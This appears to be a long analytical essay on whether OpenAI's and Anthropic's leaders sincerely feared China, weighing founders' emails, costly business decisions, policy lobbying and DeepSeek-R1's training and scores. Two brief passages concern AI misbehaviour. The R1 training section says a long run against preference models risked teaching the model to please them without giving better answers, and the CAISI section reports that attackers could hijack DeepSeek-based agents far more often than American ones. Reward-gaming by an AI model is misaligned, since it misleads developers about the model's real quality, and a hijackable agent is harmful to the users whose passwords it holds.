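The founders discuss China as a threat only once in the 2015 to 2018 emails in Habryka's archive. On 21 July 2017, the day after China published its AI plan, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about it. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course."

Brockman replied "100% agreed" and set out three stages. OpenAI would remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company that also made hardware in 2018, and eventually turn into a "government project". He wrote question marks instead of a date for the last stage. The only other uses of the word "Chinese" are in two updates on OpenAI's robot hand, which was learning to spin a pair of Chinese exercise balls.

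Google and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, come up far more often than China. The founders and their close colleagues treat one or both as a rival in 15 messages across nine exchanges. The table lists these exchanges and the one about China.

| Date | Writers | Rival | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Google | Someone else should build AI first |
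| November 2015 | Musk | Google and Facebook | OpenAI's budget must not look hopeless beside theirs |
| December 2015 | Altman (two messages) | DeepMind | It is about to make OpenAI's recruits huge counteroffers |
| 19 February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind | It is more likely to succeed every year |
| 21–22 February 2016 | Brockman, Musk | Google and DeepMind | Google will fight to keep a researcher; a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" |
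| 12 July 2017 | Sutskever | Google | New chips could make OpenAI almost its equal in compute |
| 21 July 2017 | Musk, Brockman | China | It will do anything to get OpenAI's work |
| 20 September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman | DeepMind | Its head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship" |
| 31 January–1 February 2018 | Andrej Karpathy of Tesla, Musk, Brockman (five messages) | Google, with DeepMind | OpenAI is heading for "certain failure" relative to Google |
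| 26 December 2018 | Musk | DeepMind and Google | OpenAI has no chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change |

Six of the 15 messages are mainly about salaries, recruits, budgets, reputation or published papers. In the other nine, the writers worry about who will have the best AI. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told him that they shared his fear that Hassabis, who led DeepMind in London, could use AI to become a dictator. In 2024 Altman warned of a different danger, AI in the hands of authoritarian governments.

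The 2026 trial record follows the same pattern. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists the exhibits the court released as the trial began. The China exchange is in exhibit 631. Four of the exhibits she describes concern DeepMind or Google, and two of these are not in Habryka's archive. In one, from November 2015, Musk suggested calling the new laboratory Freemind, to contrast with what he saw as DeepMind's wish to rule everyone. In the other, from December 2016, he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI might not catch up.

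The founders had good reason to fear Google more than China. Sutskever estimated that Google's research division had about 100,000 graphics chips at a time when OpenAI had 600. In January 2018 Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, sent Musk someone else's count of the papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had the most, with 83, followed by four American universities with 20 to 30 each.

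But this also makes the 2017 claim to intelligence officials harder to believe. If OpenAI's leaders had thought that China was running a Manhattan Project for AGI, it would have alarmed them at least as much as anything DeepMind was doing. That summer and autumn they argued about money, hardware and who would control AGI, and the Chinese government comes up once in the surviving emails. In January 2018 Musk told Altman, Brockman and Sutskever that without drastic action "everyone except for Google" would become irrelevant. Brockman's long reply did not mention China.

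In the same reply, Brockman wrote that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook. Some opponents of nuclear weapons used this Cold War slogan to mean that living under communism was better than dying in a nuclear war. Brockman meant that OpenAI would rather lose the race than destroy the world trying to win it. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. The email was about competing with Google, so he may not have had any country in mind, but he would probably have chosen another slogan if he had been preoccupied with the Chinese Communist Party.

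The draft of OpenAI's charter that Altman sent to Musk in April 2018 also warned of a race that left no time for safety precautions. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. A laboratory run by the Chinese state would probably not have qualified, but the draft doesn't mention China or any other country.

### How the emails reached the public

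The collection is a poor sample of what the founders discussed, because lawyers and publicists chose most of it for a dispute about OpenAI's structure. Musk accused OpenAI of breaching its duties as a charity. OpenAI answered that he had also wanted a for-profit company, and published selected emails to prove it. They included the exchange about China, and Musk's remark about "another reason to change course" helped OpenAI's case. Neither side had much reason to look for other messages about China.

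Each side also had a commercial interest. Musk owns a competing AI company, and in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, Altman described the lawsuit as a matter of business competition. OpenAI complained in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk "cherry-picks and publishes snippets" from Brockman's private journal. The same caution applies to OpenAI's own selection. A block of text after Brockman's remark about a government project is blacked out, and it could contain more about China or something unrelated.

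The founders also kept some subjects out of their emails. Musk responded to Brockman's plan by suggesting they talk over the weekend. In December 2018, Altman told Musk he would rather not discuss fundraising or hardware by email. A foreign rival or a request to the government was most likely to come up in discussions of those subjects, so more than one in ten of the founders' conversations may have been about China.

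The trial did not settle what OpenAI's early leaders thought about China. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI after three weeks and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Her decision concerned what OpenAI owed Musk and the public as a charity and did not depend on the leaders' views of China.

Even so, the emails are better evidence than the magazine's interviews of what the founders worried about at the time, because the founders wrote them without knowing how the argument about China would develop. Hedley, Clark and the intelligence official spoke after Altman had become famous for making that argument. Their interviews are better evidence of what happened in meetings that have no public record.

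### Whose conviction it was

Musk's email is the best evidence in these records that an early OpenAI leader was sincerely worried about China before 2024. He was writing privately, he had just read relevant news, and he was worried about theft, which also troubled Altman and Aschenbrenner in 2024. Self-interest may have influenced him, because he already wanted to change OpenAI's structure and China gave him another argument for doing so. A single email also can't show how much China mattered to him, especially when he wrote about DeepMind so often.

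Brockman's "100% agreed" is weaker evidence, because OpenAI depended on Musk's money at the time and agreeing with him had no downside. In the same year, Brockman reportedly wanted to invite China to a bidding war. He could have held both views, since a company that expects theft might try to sell first, but together they don't show a settled fear of what China would do with AGI.

Musk did not copy Altman into the exchange about China. In the emails Altman wrote between 2015 and 2018, the only thing he calls Chinese is the robot's exercise balls. All his known warnings about China from those years come from meetings with officials whose money he wanted. If he found the claim useful, one would expect him to seem indifferent to China in private except when asking for something, and the record is close to that. The sample is too small and selective to prove this, and he may have talked about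 China with people not involved in the lawsuit.

Altman's later statements don't fit a steady conviction well either. He spoke of cooperation at an event in Beijing in 2023 and warned readers in Washington a year later, and each message suited its audience. He could still have come to believe the warning, because these emails become sparse after Musk left the board and can't show what Altman thought by 2024. By then his company had far more to gain or lose from American policy on China, and its decisions about money, customers and security are another way to judge how seriously he took the threat.

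## Whether the companies acted at a cost on the threat they described

Altman and Amodei lost very little by warning about China, so a leader could do it whether he feared a Chinese lead or merely found the fear useful. Turning away customers costs money, and a leader needs a reason to accept the loss. The economist Michael Spence used the same idea in 1973 to explain why employers might pay graduates more even if a degree taught nothing useful. If less able students find a degree too hard to get, having one is evidence of ability.

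### When an action shows belief

Suppose an action costs a company *C* and brings in *G* through sales, protection from rivals or political favour. A leader who doesn't care about China acts only if *G* is greater than *C*. A leader who sincerely fears a Chinese lead also places a value *B* on making one less likely, so this leader acts if *B* + *G* is greater than *C*. The action therefore lets us tell the two apart only if *C* is between *G* and *B* + *G*. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars.

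| Action | *C* | *G* | *B* | Fearful leader | Indifferent leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying against a state law | 1 | 50 | 20 | Acts | Acts |
| Dropping some customers, for a large return | 300 | 400 | 250 | Acts | Acts |
| Dropping some customers, for a small return | 300 | 100 | 250 | Acts | Does not act |
| Dropping most customers | 3,000 | 100 | 250 | Does not act | Does not act |

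Only the third action is any evidence of belief. Outsiders can often estimate what an action cost a company but seldom what the company gained from it, so most arguments about the companies' motives are really about the gain, *G*. The test also can't distinguish conviction from motivated belief, since a leader who has talked himself into fearing China will accept a loss to act on that fear too.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from China

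In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would soon block their access to its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI did not officially serve China, but many developers there reached the API through virtual private networks, which hid their location. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) described the block as enforcement of an existing policy and OpenAI's motive as unclear. A month earlier, the company had reported cutting off at least five covert influence operations.

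OpenAI's block took effect on 9 July, 16 days before Altman's article. GZERO Media pointed out that neither government had forced OpenAI to act, and called the decision "likely prophylactic". This voluntary step would be good evidence that OpenAI believed Altman's claim about the threat if it had cost the company much.

OpenAI's crackdown on access from China probably didn't cost it much, because Microsoft went on selling OpenAI's models there through Azure, the cloud service it runs in China with a local partner. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure China offers Chinese businesses a loophole to OpenAI’s departure*, Microsoft invited developers to move to Azure the day after OpenAI announced the crackdown, and OpenAI receives 20% of what Microsoft earns from selling OpenAI's models. A Chinese developer who switched from paying OpenAI $1,000 a month to paying Azure the same amount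 would still have brought OpenAI $200 a month, and Microsoft would have paid for the computing.

PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed its Azure offering had not changed. That October, Microsoft did close the accounts of individual users in mainland China, which Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* attributes to local regulations. Businesses could still subscribe, so if OpenAI's aim was to keep its models from organisations that might help the Chinese state, the wrong customers lost access. However, OpenAI may have had no right to stop Microsoft, so the loophole doesn't show that Altman was content with it.

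The block also sent customers to Chinese competitors. Within hours, Alibaba and Zhipu were advertising their own models to OpenAI's users. A leader might accept that loss to stop Chinese developers from training on his company's outputs, whether he was worried about Chinese progress or only wanted to protect his product. Because the block cost OpenAI little and could plausibly have benefited it commercially, it is weak evidence for either motive.

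### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic also barred users in China, but Chinese companies could get round the ban through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. On 4 September 2025 it extended the ban to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer.

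Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* the ban would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. Semafor called it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had blocked access the year before, and the new element was the ownership test. Five months later, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) put the forgone revenue at "several hundred million dollars". The higher figure may reflect Anthropic's growth, but both figures come from the company, which has not said what period they cover.

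Anthropic had recently reported annualised revenue of more than $5 billion. A loss of $200 million would be 4% of that, and a loss of $500 million would be 10%. Either would be significant, but the loss of profit was smaller because Anthropic could sell some of the computing capacity freed by the ban to other customers. It was so short of capacity that it had begun limiting its heaviest subscribers' weekly use a week before the ban. It had also announced $13 billion of new investment two days before the ban, so it could afford to give up the revenue.

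Anthropic openly stated part of what it stood to gain from the ban. It said that Chinese-owned customers could use its models for distillation and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries, a group that includes Anthropic. The ban may also have earned it goodwill in Congress, which is useful to a company that sells to the government and wants laws passed.

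Even so, of all the ways the companies treated customers, Anthropic's ban is the best evidence of belief in the threat. If the ban had paid for itself, Anthropic's rivals would have had much the same reason to adopt one, since Chinese developers could train on their models too. Three months later, Anthropic told the Senate that no other frontier company had adopted such a ban. Customers it turned away could go to OpenAI or Google, which made the ban more expensive for Anthropic and less useful for security. A leader interested only in money would probably have looked for a gesture that lost less revenue.

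The decision is evidence of what Amodei believed in September 2025, though, 11 months after his essay on the entente and eight months after DeepSeek-R1. He may have been just as convinced in 2024, but the decision doesn't prove it.

When Amodei made his February 2026 statement, the Pentagon was threatening to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label previously reserved for American adversaries, because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He had an obvious reason to remind readers of what Anthropic had given up to oppose China. But refusing the Pentagon risked contracts and government goodwill, and someone who put beating China above everything else would have found it hard to refuse the American military anything. Amodei's fear of autocracy seems to have been real but limited by other commitments, as his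 argument since 2023 about small groups controlling powerful AI suggests.

### Anthropic and the chip controls

Anthropic doesn't sell chips, so it loses no sales when the government bans chip sales to China. The controls hold back its Chinese competitors, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and may also leave more chips for American buyers. Commercially, then, Anthropic gains from the controls at almost no cost, and its support for them would prove nothing if it had no other cost.

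Supporting chip controls put Anthropic publicly at odds with the Trump administration. On 2 December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He urged the administration to resist pressure to let China buy chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which is far better for training than the H20. He said that relaxing the controls would come to look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Six days later, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. In January 2026, Amodei publicly compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

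By then Nvidia was a supplier to Anthropic and had agreed, in November, to invest up to $10 billion in it. Few companies that thought the issue minor would compare an investor's exports to arming North Korea. However, there is no published figure for the cost to Anthropic, which was partly protected from losing Nvidia's support because it also trained on chips designed by Google and Amazon. Its relations with the White House were poor for other reasons as well. In October 2025 Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused it of using fear to win regulations that suited it.

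Chhabra softened the disagreement where he could, praising both Trump administrations for earlier restrictions and blaming Biden's for moving too slowly. He also described Chinese weakness in detail, telling senators that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that American designs were produced in perhaps a hundred times the quantity. Clark had likewise told a House committee in June 2025 that DeepSeek's models were about six months behind the American frontier on Anthropic's own security tests (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

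Leaders who only wanted to frighten Congress would have left those figures out. But including them did little to weaken a company's case for chip controls, since the company could present Chinese weakness as proof that the controls work and Chinese strength as proof that they need tightening.

### The California bill

OpenAI used the China argument against regulation less than four weeks after Altman's article. On 21 August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead, because national rules would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China". Kwon cited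 Altman's article in support and warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

A law that binds only American companies could help their Chinese rivals, and SB 1047 would have come close to doing that in practice. Even DeepSeek-V3, released four months later, used only about a thirtieth of the computing power at which the bill would have applied. But how much the bill helped Chinese companies would depend on how much it slowed American ones, and Kwon gave no estimate of that. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

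Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the same bill, SB 1047, on the same day. Anthropic had already obtained amendments, and he said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it in September. Seven weeks after writing to Newsom, Amodei published a strategy for military superiority over autocracies, so a leader could evidently fear China without opposing the bill. OpenAI would have had to comply with SB 1047, so we would expect it to oppose the bill whether or not Altman believed his own article.

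OpenAI made the argument again the following August, when Newsom was considering other AI legislation. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked him to imagine the Space Race if California had imposed rules on its aerospace industry that impeded innovation. Lehane (2025) wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit from inconsistent standards that burdened their competitors.

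In the same letter he said that OpenAI intended to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, and asked California to treat companies that signed it as complying with state rules. OpenAI was therefore willing to accept such safety requirements. Its real objection was to having to follow several different sets of them, which is a reasonable complaint for any large company and has little to do with China.

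### Copyright and DeepSeek

OpenAI made its most ambitious use of the argument in March 2025, in a submission to the White House science office, which was drafting an AI action plan. Lehane (2025) called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and said the American lead was narrowing. He asked for wider exports to friendly countries, public support for data centres, faster government purchasing, freedom to train on copyrighted work and federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

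Lehane argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted books and articles whatever the law said. If American courts decided that training on such works wasn't fair use (the exception that allows some copying without permission), American developers would have less data and "the race for AI is effectively over". He also repeated Altman's phrase from the previous July, that America's lead was "far from guaranteed".

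The conclusion doesn't follow, because developers who can't take the material free can pay for it. OpenAI had already bought licences from the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp. American developers couldn't practically negotiate with the owner of every web page, so an adverse ruling could still have left them without some data. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #11*, suggested compulsory licences like those for music on the radio, under which authors would be paid and developers would still have the data. He thought OpenAI's legal position was defensible but its rhetoric about China was disingenuous.

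*The New York Times* had been suing OpenAI over training data since December 2023, so OpenAI stood to save a great deal of money if the government took its side. Meyer (2025) makes the connection in his headline, *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*.

One sign that a company believes what it says in a document like this is a request that would hurt the company itself. Lehane wanted the government to keep AI systems as well as chips from China, but OpenAI had already stopped serving Chinese developers directly. He also suggested stricter security for model weights and staff at data centres abroad. OpenAI would have had to pay for some of this, and the suggestion fits Altman's earlier worry about theft. Lehane also proposed requiring AI companies to give public universities computing power so that the universities could train more people to work with AI. This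 would have cost OpenAI money too, but it is weak evidence that the company feared China. Most of his other requests would have saved OpenAI money or brought it business.

### Power and data centres

Both companies cited China when they asked for more electricity. Clark told the House committee that the United States needed 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027 to lead in AI. That October Lehane (2025) asked the White House to aim for 100 gigawatts a year and close the "electron gap". He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51. He also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers of equipment and materials.

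The gap was real, although much of the new capacity in both countries was solar, which produces far less than its rated power over a year. But it was an odd reason for alarm about Chinese AI, because extra electricity would not make up for the chips China lacked. In Chhabra's account, China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and meaningfully lagged only in computing power. The comparison better supports concern about the United States, which had the chips but might not have enough power to run them.

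OpenAI was planning ten gigawatts of data centres with its partners at a cost of $500 billion, so it would have needed cheap power and credit even without Chinese competition. The request may have been sincere, but it doesn't show what Altman believed. The following month, OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" for its borrowing. After a hostile public reaction, Altman said the company didn't want government guarantees for its data centres.

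### Amodei's position on open models in July 2026

In July 2026 Amodei rejected a ban on open-weight models and asked instead for tighter rules on chips and distillation. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free open-weight models limit what it can charge. If it had only wanted protection from Chinese competitors, it would have favored the ban.

He did not seek a ban on open models, the measure that would have helped Anthropic most, and this counts slightly in favour of his sincerity. But a ban had little prospect of success, because it would also have harmed American developers and could not have recalled models that people had already downloaded. The rules he did want would have slowed Anthropic's Chinese rivals and cost Anthropic nothing. However, he had supported those rules for years, and they targeted China's ability to build frontier models rather than the open release of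 models.

### The calls for a slower pace

In June 2026, Amodei was mainly asking politicians to speed up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked AI developers to slow down and proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to host evaluators.

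If the 2024 warnings were right that whoever builds powerful AI first will dominate permanently, and China is a few months behind, slowing down looks reckless. China's lag was about as short in 2026 as in late 2024, so a receding threat cannot explain why the company leaders relaxed.

Amodei could give the same reply as to Tegmark, that a protected lead is what makes slowing down possible. Suppose Chinese developers are four months behind and keep up their speed while American developers halve theirs. The lead would shrink by one month every two months and disappear after eight months. A 12-month lead would let the Americans go at half speed for two years, and a 24-month lead for four years. Anthropic had said in a May 2026 paper that the democracies might secure leads of that length, and argued that their task was "largely to avoid squandering our advantage".

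The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would probably slow down somewhat if the Americans did. It still shows why Amodei could want both chip controls and more caution, as he did in January 2026. Clark had told Congress in 2025 that winning the race was necessary but "not sufficient". On this view, China was always one of two dangers, and Amodei changed which one he put first as AI systems began to help build their successors.

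The call for a slower pace also suited Anthropic. If everyone slows down together, the leading companies keep their places, and Anthropic had filed draft papers for a stock market listing in June, as The Decoder noted. He offered to slow down only if others did, which required no sacrifice from Anthropic until they accepted. The step Anthropic took alone was to admit evaluators, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up speed.

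Altman's agreement is harder to reconcile with his earlier warnings. In August 2025 his company told California that inconsistent safety rules could help China, and 13 months later he accepted that the whole industry should slow down. The two positions are compatible if China slows down as well, because his company had objected to rules that would bind only Americans. But that depends on cooperation with Beijing, which he had hoped for in 2023 but did not mention in the parts of his July 2024 article that reporters quoted. In 2023 he had also proposed a limit on the yearly growth of AI capabilities, and by September 2026 he was closer to that proposal than to the claim that there was "no third option".

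## Whether DeepSeek-R1 bore out the warnings of 2024

A country can slow down more safely if it has a longer lead. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that made the American lead look very short, and a week later Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% in one day. R1 came out six months after Altman's article and three months after Amodei's essay, so it looked like proof that both men had been right to worry.

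### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust its weights to make the better attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes using problems that a computer can mark. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against tests, so nobody has to write out reasoning for the model to imitate.

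They first tried this on the base version of V3, which had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant, and called the result R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer received a reward *r*, and the training program worked out how much better or worse it was than the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets *A* = +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves hard problems some of the time.

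Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and as it learned to go back over its work, it used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often. OpenAI had kept its method for o1 secret, so R1-Zero provided valuable public evidence that a simple training method could produce a reasoning model.

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use, because it mixed Chinese and English and wrote poorly. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base in four stages:

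1. It trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer many problems, kept about 600,000 good answers, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and trained the base model on all of them.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, partly with models that predict which answers people prefer. It used those models for only the final 400 steps, because a longer run risked teaching R1 to please them without giving better answers.

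Training DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at the rental price DeepSeek had assumed for V3. These figures exclude the training of V3 and the experiments on smaller models.

### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek's engineers took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports, because they found it hard to reach o1 from mainland China.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
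|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1's lead over o1 on the AIME was less than a fifth of one question, so the two models were level there. R1 was well behind o1 on obscure facts, which a model can't work out by reasoning. On Epoch's index, R1 scores 139.3 and o1, which was six weeks old when R1 was released, scores 142.3. The intervals around these scores overlap, so R1 may have been as good as o1. But OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger successor to o1.

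DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. Over the following weekend DeepSeek's chatbot became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. On Monday 27 January technology shares fell around the world, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* attributes the worldwide fall to the app's popularity, which appeared to undermine investors' assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power.

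RAND links the fall to V3's reported training cost as well as to R1's price. DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier, though few people outside the industry noticed, so the fall is a poor measure of how much anyone learned about Chinese AI that day.

### How Altman and Amodei responded

Altman posted on X late that Monday. He called R1 "an impressive model, particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", promised that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models", and said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". Windows Central's *Sam Altman says DeepSeek's R1 cost-effective AI is impressive* (2025) adds that he planned to continue with OpenAI's research roadmap.

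Six months earlier, Altman had written in *The Washington Post* that there was "no third option" between democratic and authoritarian AI. When a Chinese company came close to matching his best released model, he responded much as he might have to a good product from Google. He had customers and investors to reassure that night, so he may still have been concerned, but his response shows that he could describe Chinese competition without mentioning danger when alarm would have hurt his company. Six weeks later, when OpenAI wanted help from the White House, it called DeepSeek state-controlled.

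Altman did revise his estimate of how close China was. Answering questions on Reddit on 31 January, he said that OpenAI would keep producing better models but would "maintain less of a lead" than in previous years. This is the clearest case of Altman changing his view in response to a Chinese model. The change came within days of the evidence and was roughly in proportion to it.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated". He thought V3 was the real innovation and R1 was much less interesting, because R1 "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done with o1. He did not mention R1-Zero, which was more original research, though American laboratories may already have known what it showed.

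His main argument was that V3's low training cost was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year, so by early 2025 a developer should have been able to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o for a third or a quarter of the original cost. He judged V3 to be worse than those models and counted that as another factor of two, so a training cost about eight times lower fit the trend.

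The numbers support him. He said Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost about five to nine times as much as V3, which cost $5.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that training Sonnet took 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about eight times its figure for V3, though it calls the Sonnet estimate speculative.

Amodei's estimate of the lag is easier to dispute. He described V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, and said that Sonnet was still much better at real-world coding. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a reply on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objected that the Sonnet with the better coding was the newer version. That version, released in October 2024, scored 50.8 on repairing software against V3's 42.0, but by Anthropic's own figures the June version had scored only 33.4. On Epoch's index, too, the December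 V3 (132.3) falls between the June Sonnet (130.0) and the October one (134.1). By release date, V3 was therefore between two and six months behind Sonnet on both measures. Amodei's estimate was longer partly because he counted from when Anthropic trained Sonnet, several months before its release.

### Why the author of the entente strategy played R1 down

Amodei told people not to panic about DeepSeek, even though many were ready to believe that China had caught up and he wanted tighter chip controls from a new administration. This counts in favour of his sincerity, because a leader who warned about China only because it was useful would probably have played up R1.

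Amodei's description of V3 as an ordinary step on a known curve is only weak evidence, because alarm about DeepSeek was bad for Anthropic. If a Chinese company could match Claude for $6 million, investors had less reason to give Anthropic billions. People were also citing R1 as proof that export controls had failed. His description protected both his company's value and the controls he favored.

He also wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, since an expected event shouldn't change anyone's view much. His best defence is that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost, which was new and, he wrote, geopolitically significant. If Chinese engineers can do more with each chip than Washington had assumed, each chip Washington withholds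 matters more.

He wanted the controls for reasons that had little to do with R1. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. If China could get them, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would be the only ones with such AI, at least for a time, and might use it to build better AI and make their lead last. DeepSeek's few tens of thousands of chips were too few to affect either outcome. Cheaper training would not help China escape the shortage of chips, he argued, because developers put whatever they save into training larger models.

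One would expect someone with an older conviction to behave this way. Amodei admitted that the United States was ahead, as he had three weeks earlier in *The Wall Street Journal*, and still feared that it would lose the lead. The position's weakness is that few results could count against it. Someone who holds it can take a strong Chinese model as evidence that China would use more chips well, and a weak one as evidence that the controls work. Testing it would require watching whether Chinese developers stayed close over several generations of models while American companies used far more chips.

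### What R1 meant for the four claims

R1 strongly supported the claim that the best Chinese models were nearly as capable as the best American ones. The gap Epoch measured between them had been at least 5.8 points at the end of December, and R1 cut it to three. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, and on 24 January R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in its ranking that tries to discount length and formatting.

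R1 also supported the claim that China was catching up, but less strongly. DeepSeek had reproduced a new kind of model within about four months of o1-preview's release. Amodei thought this was unusually easy at the time because companies had only begun to spend money on training models to reason. A small sum therefore bought a large improvement, and any developer with a strong base model could do the same. He predicted that this "crossover point" would soon pass.

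R1 slightly weakened the claim that the Chinese state was racing to get a decisive advantage in AI. DeepSeek gave away the model's weights and explained how it was made, which a government in such a race would hardly have allowed. Officials did take notice of DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Xi Jinping received Liang and other technology executives on 17 February. But Xi's attention came after DeepSeek's success, so it can't explain that success.

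R1 provided almost no evidence about whether a Chinese lead would be dangerous, though later tests provided a little. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. That is a mild form of the influence Altman had warned about. CAISI also found that attackers could hijack software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model 12 times as often as agents built on American models. This makes DeepSeek's agents risky to trust with passwords, but it isn't evidence of hostile intent.

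### Why R1 cannot justify what leaders said in 2024

Whether a warning was justified depends on the evidence available when it was made, even if later events bear it out. R1 could not have given a leader grounds for a warning in July 2024, because OpenAI had not yet released even o1, the model whose performance R1 later came close to matching.

A successful forecast is still some evidence that the forecaster knew something. In an example with invented numbers, an observer thinks before R1's release that there is a 30% chance that a leader had good private evidence of Chinese strength. If he did, a model as good as R1 was 80% likely to appear by January 2025. If he didn't, it was still 50% likely, because Chinese laboratories were working on reasoning models either way. After R1 appears, the chance that he had good evidence is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.35), or about 41%. The observer should think somewhat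 better of the leader, but shouldn't conclude that he had such evidence.

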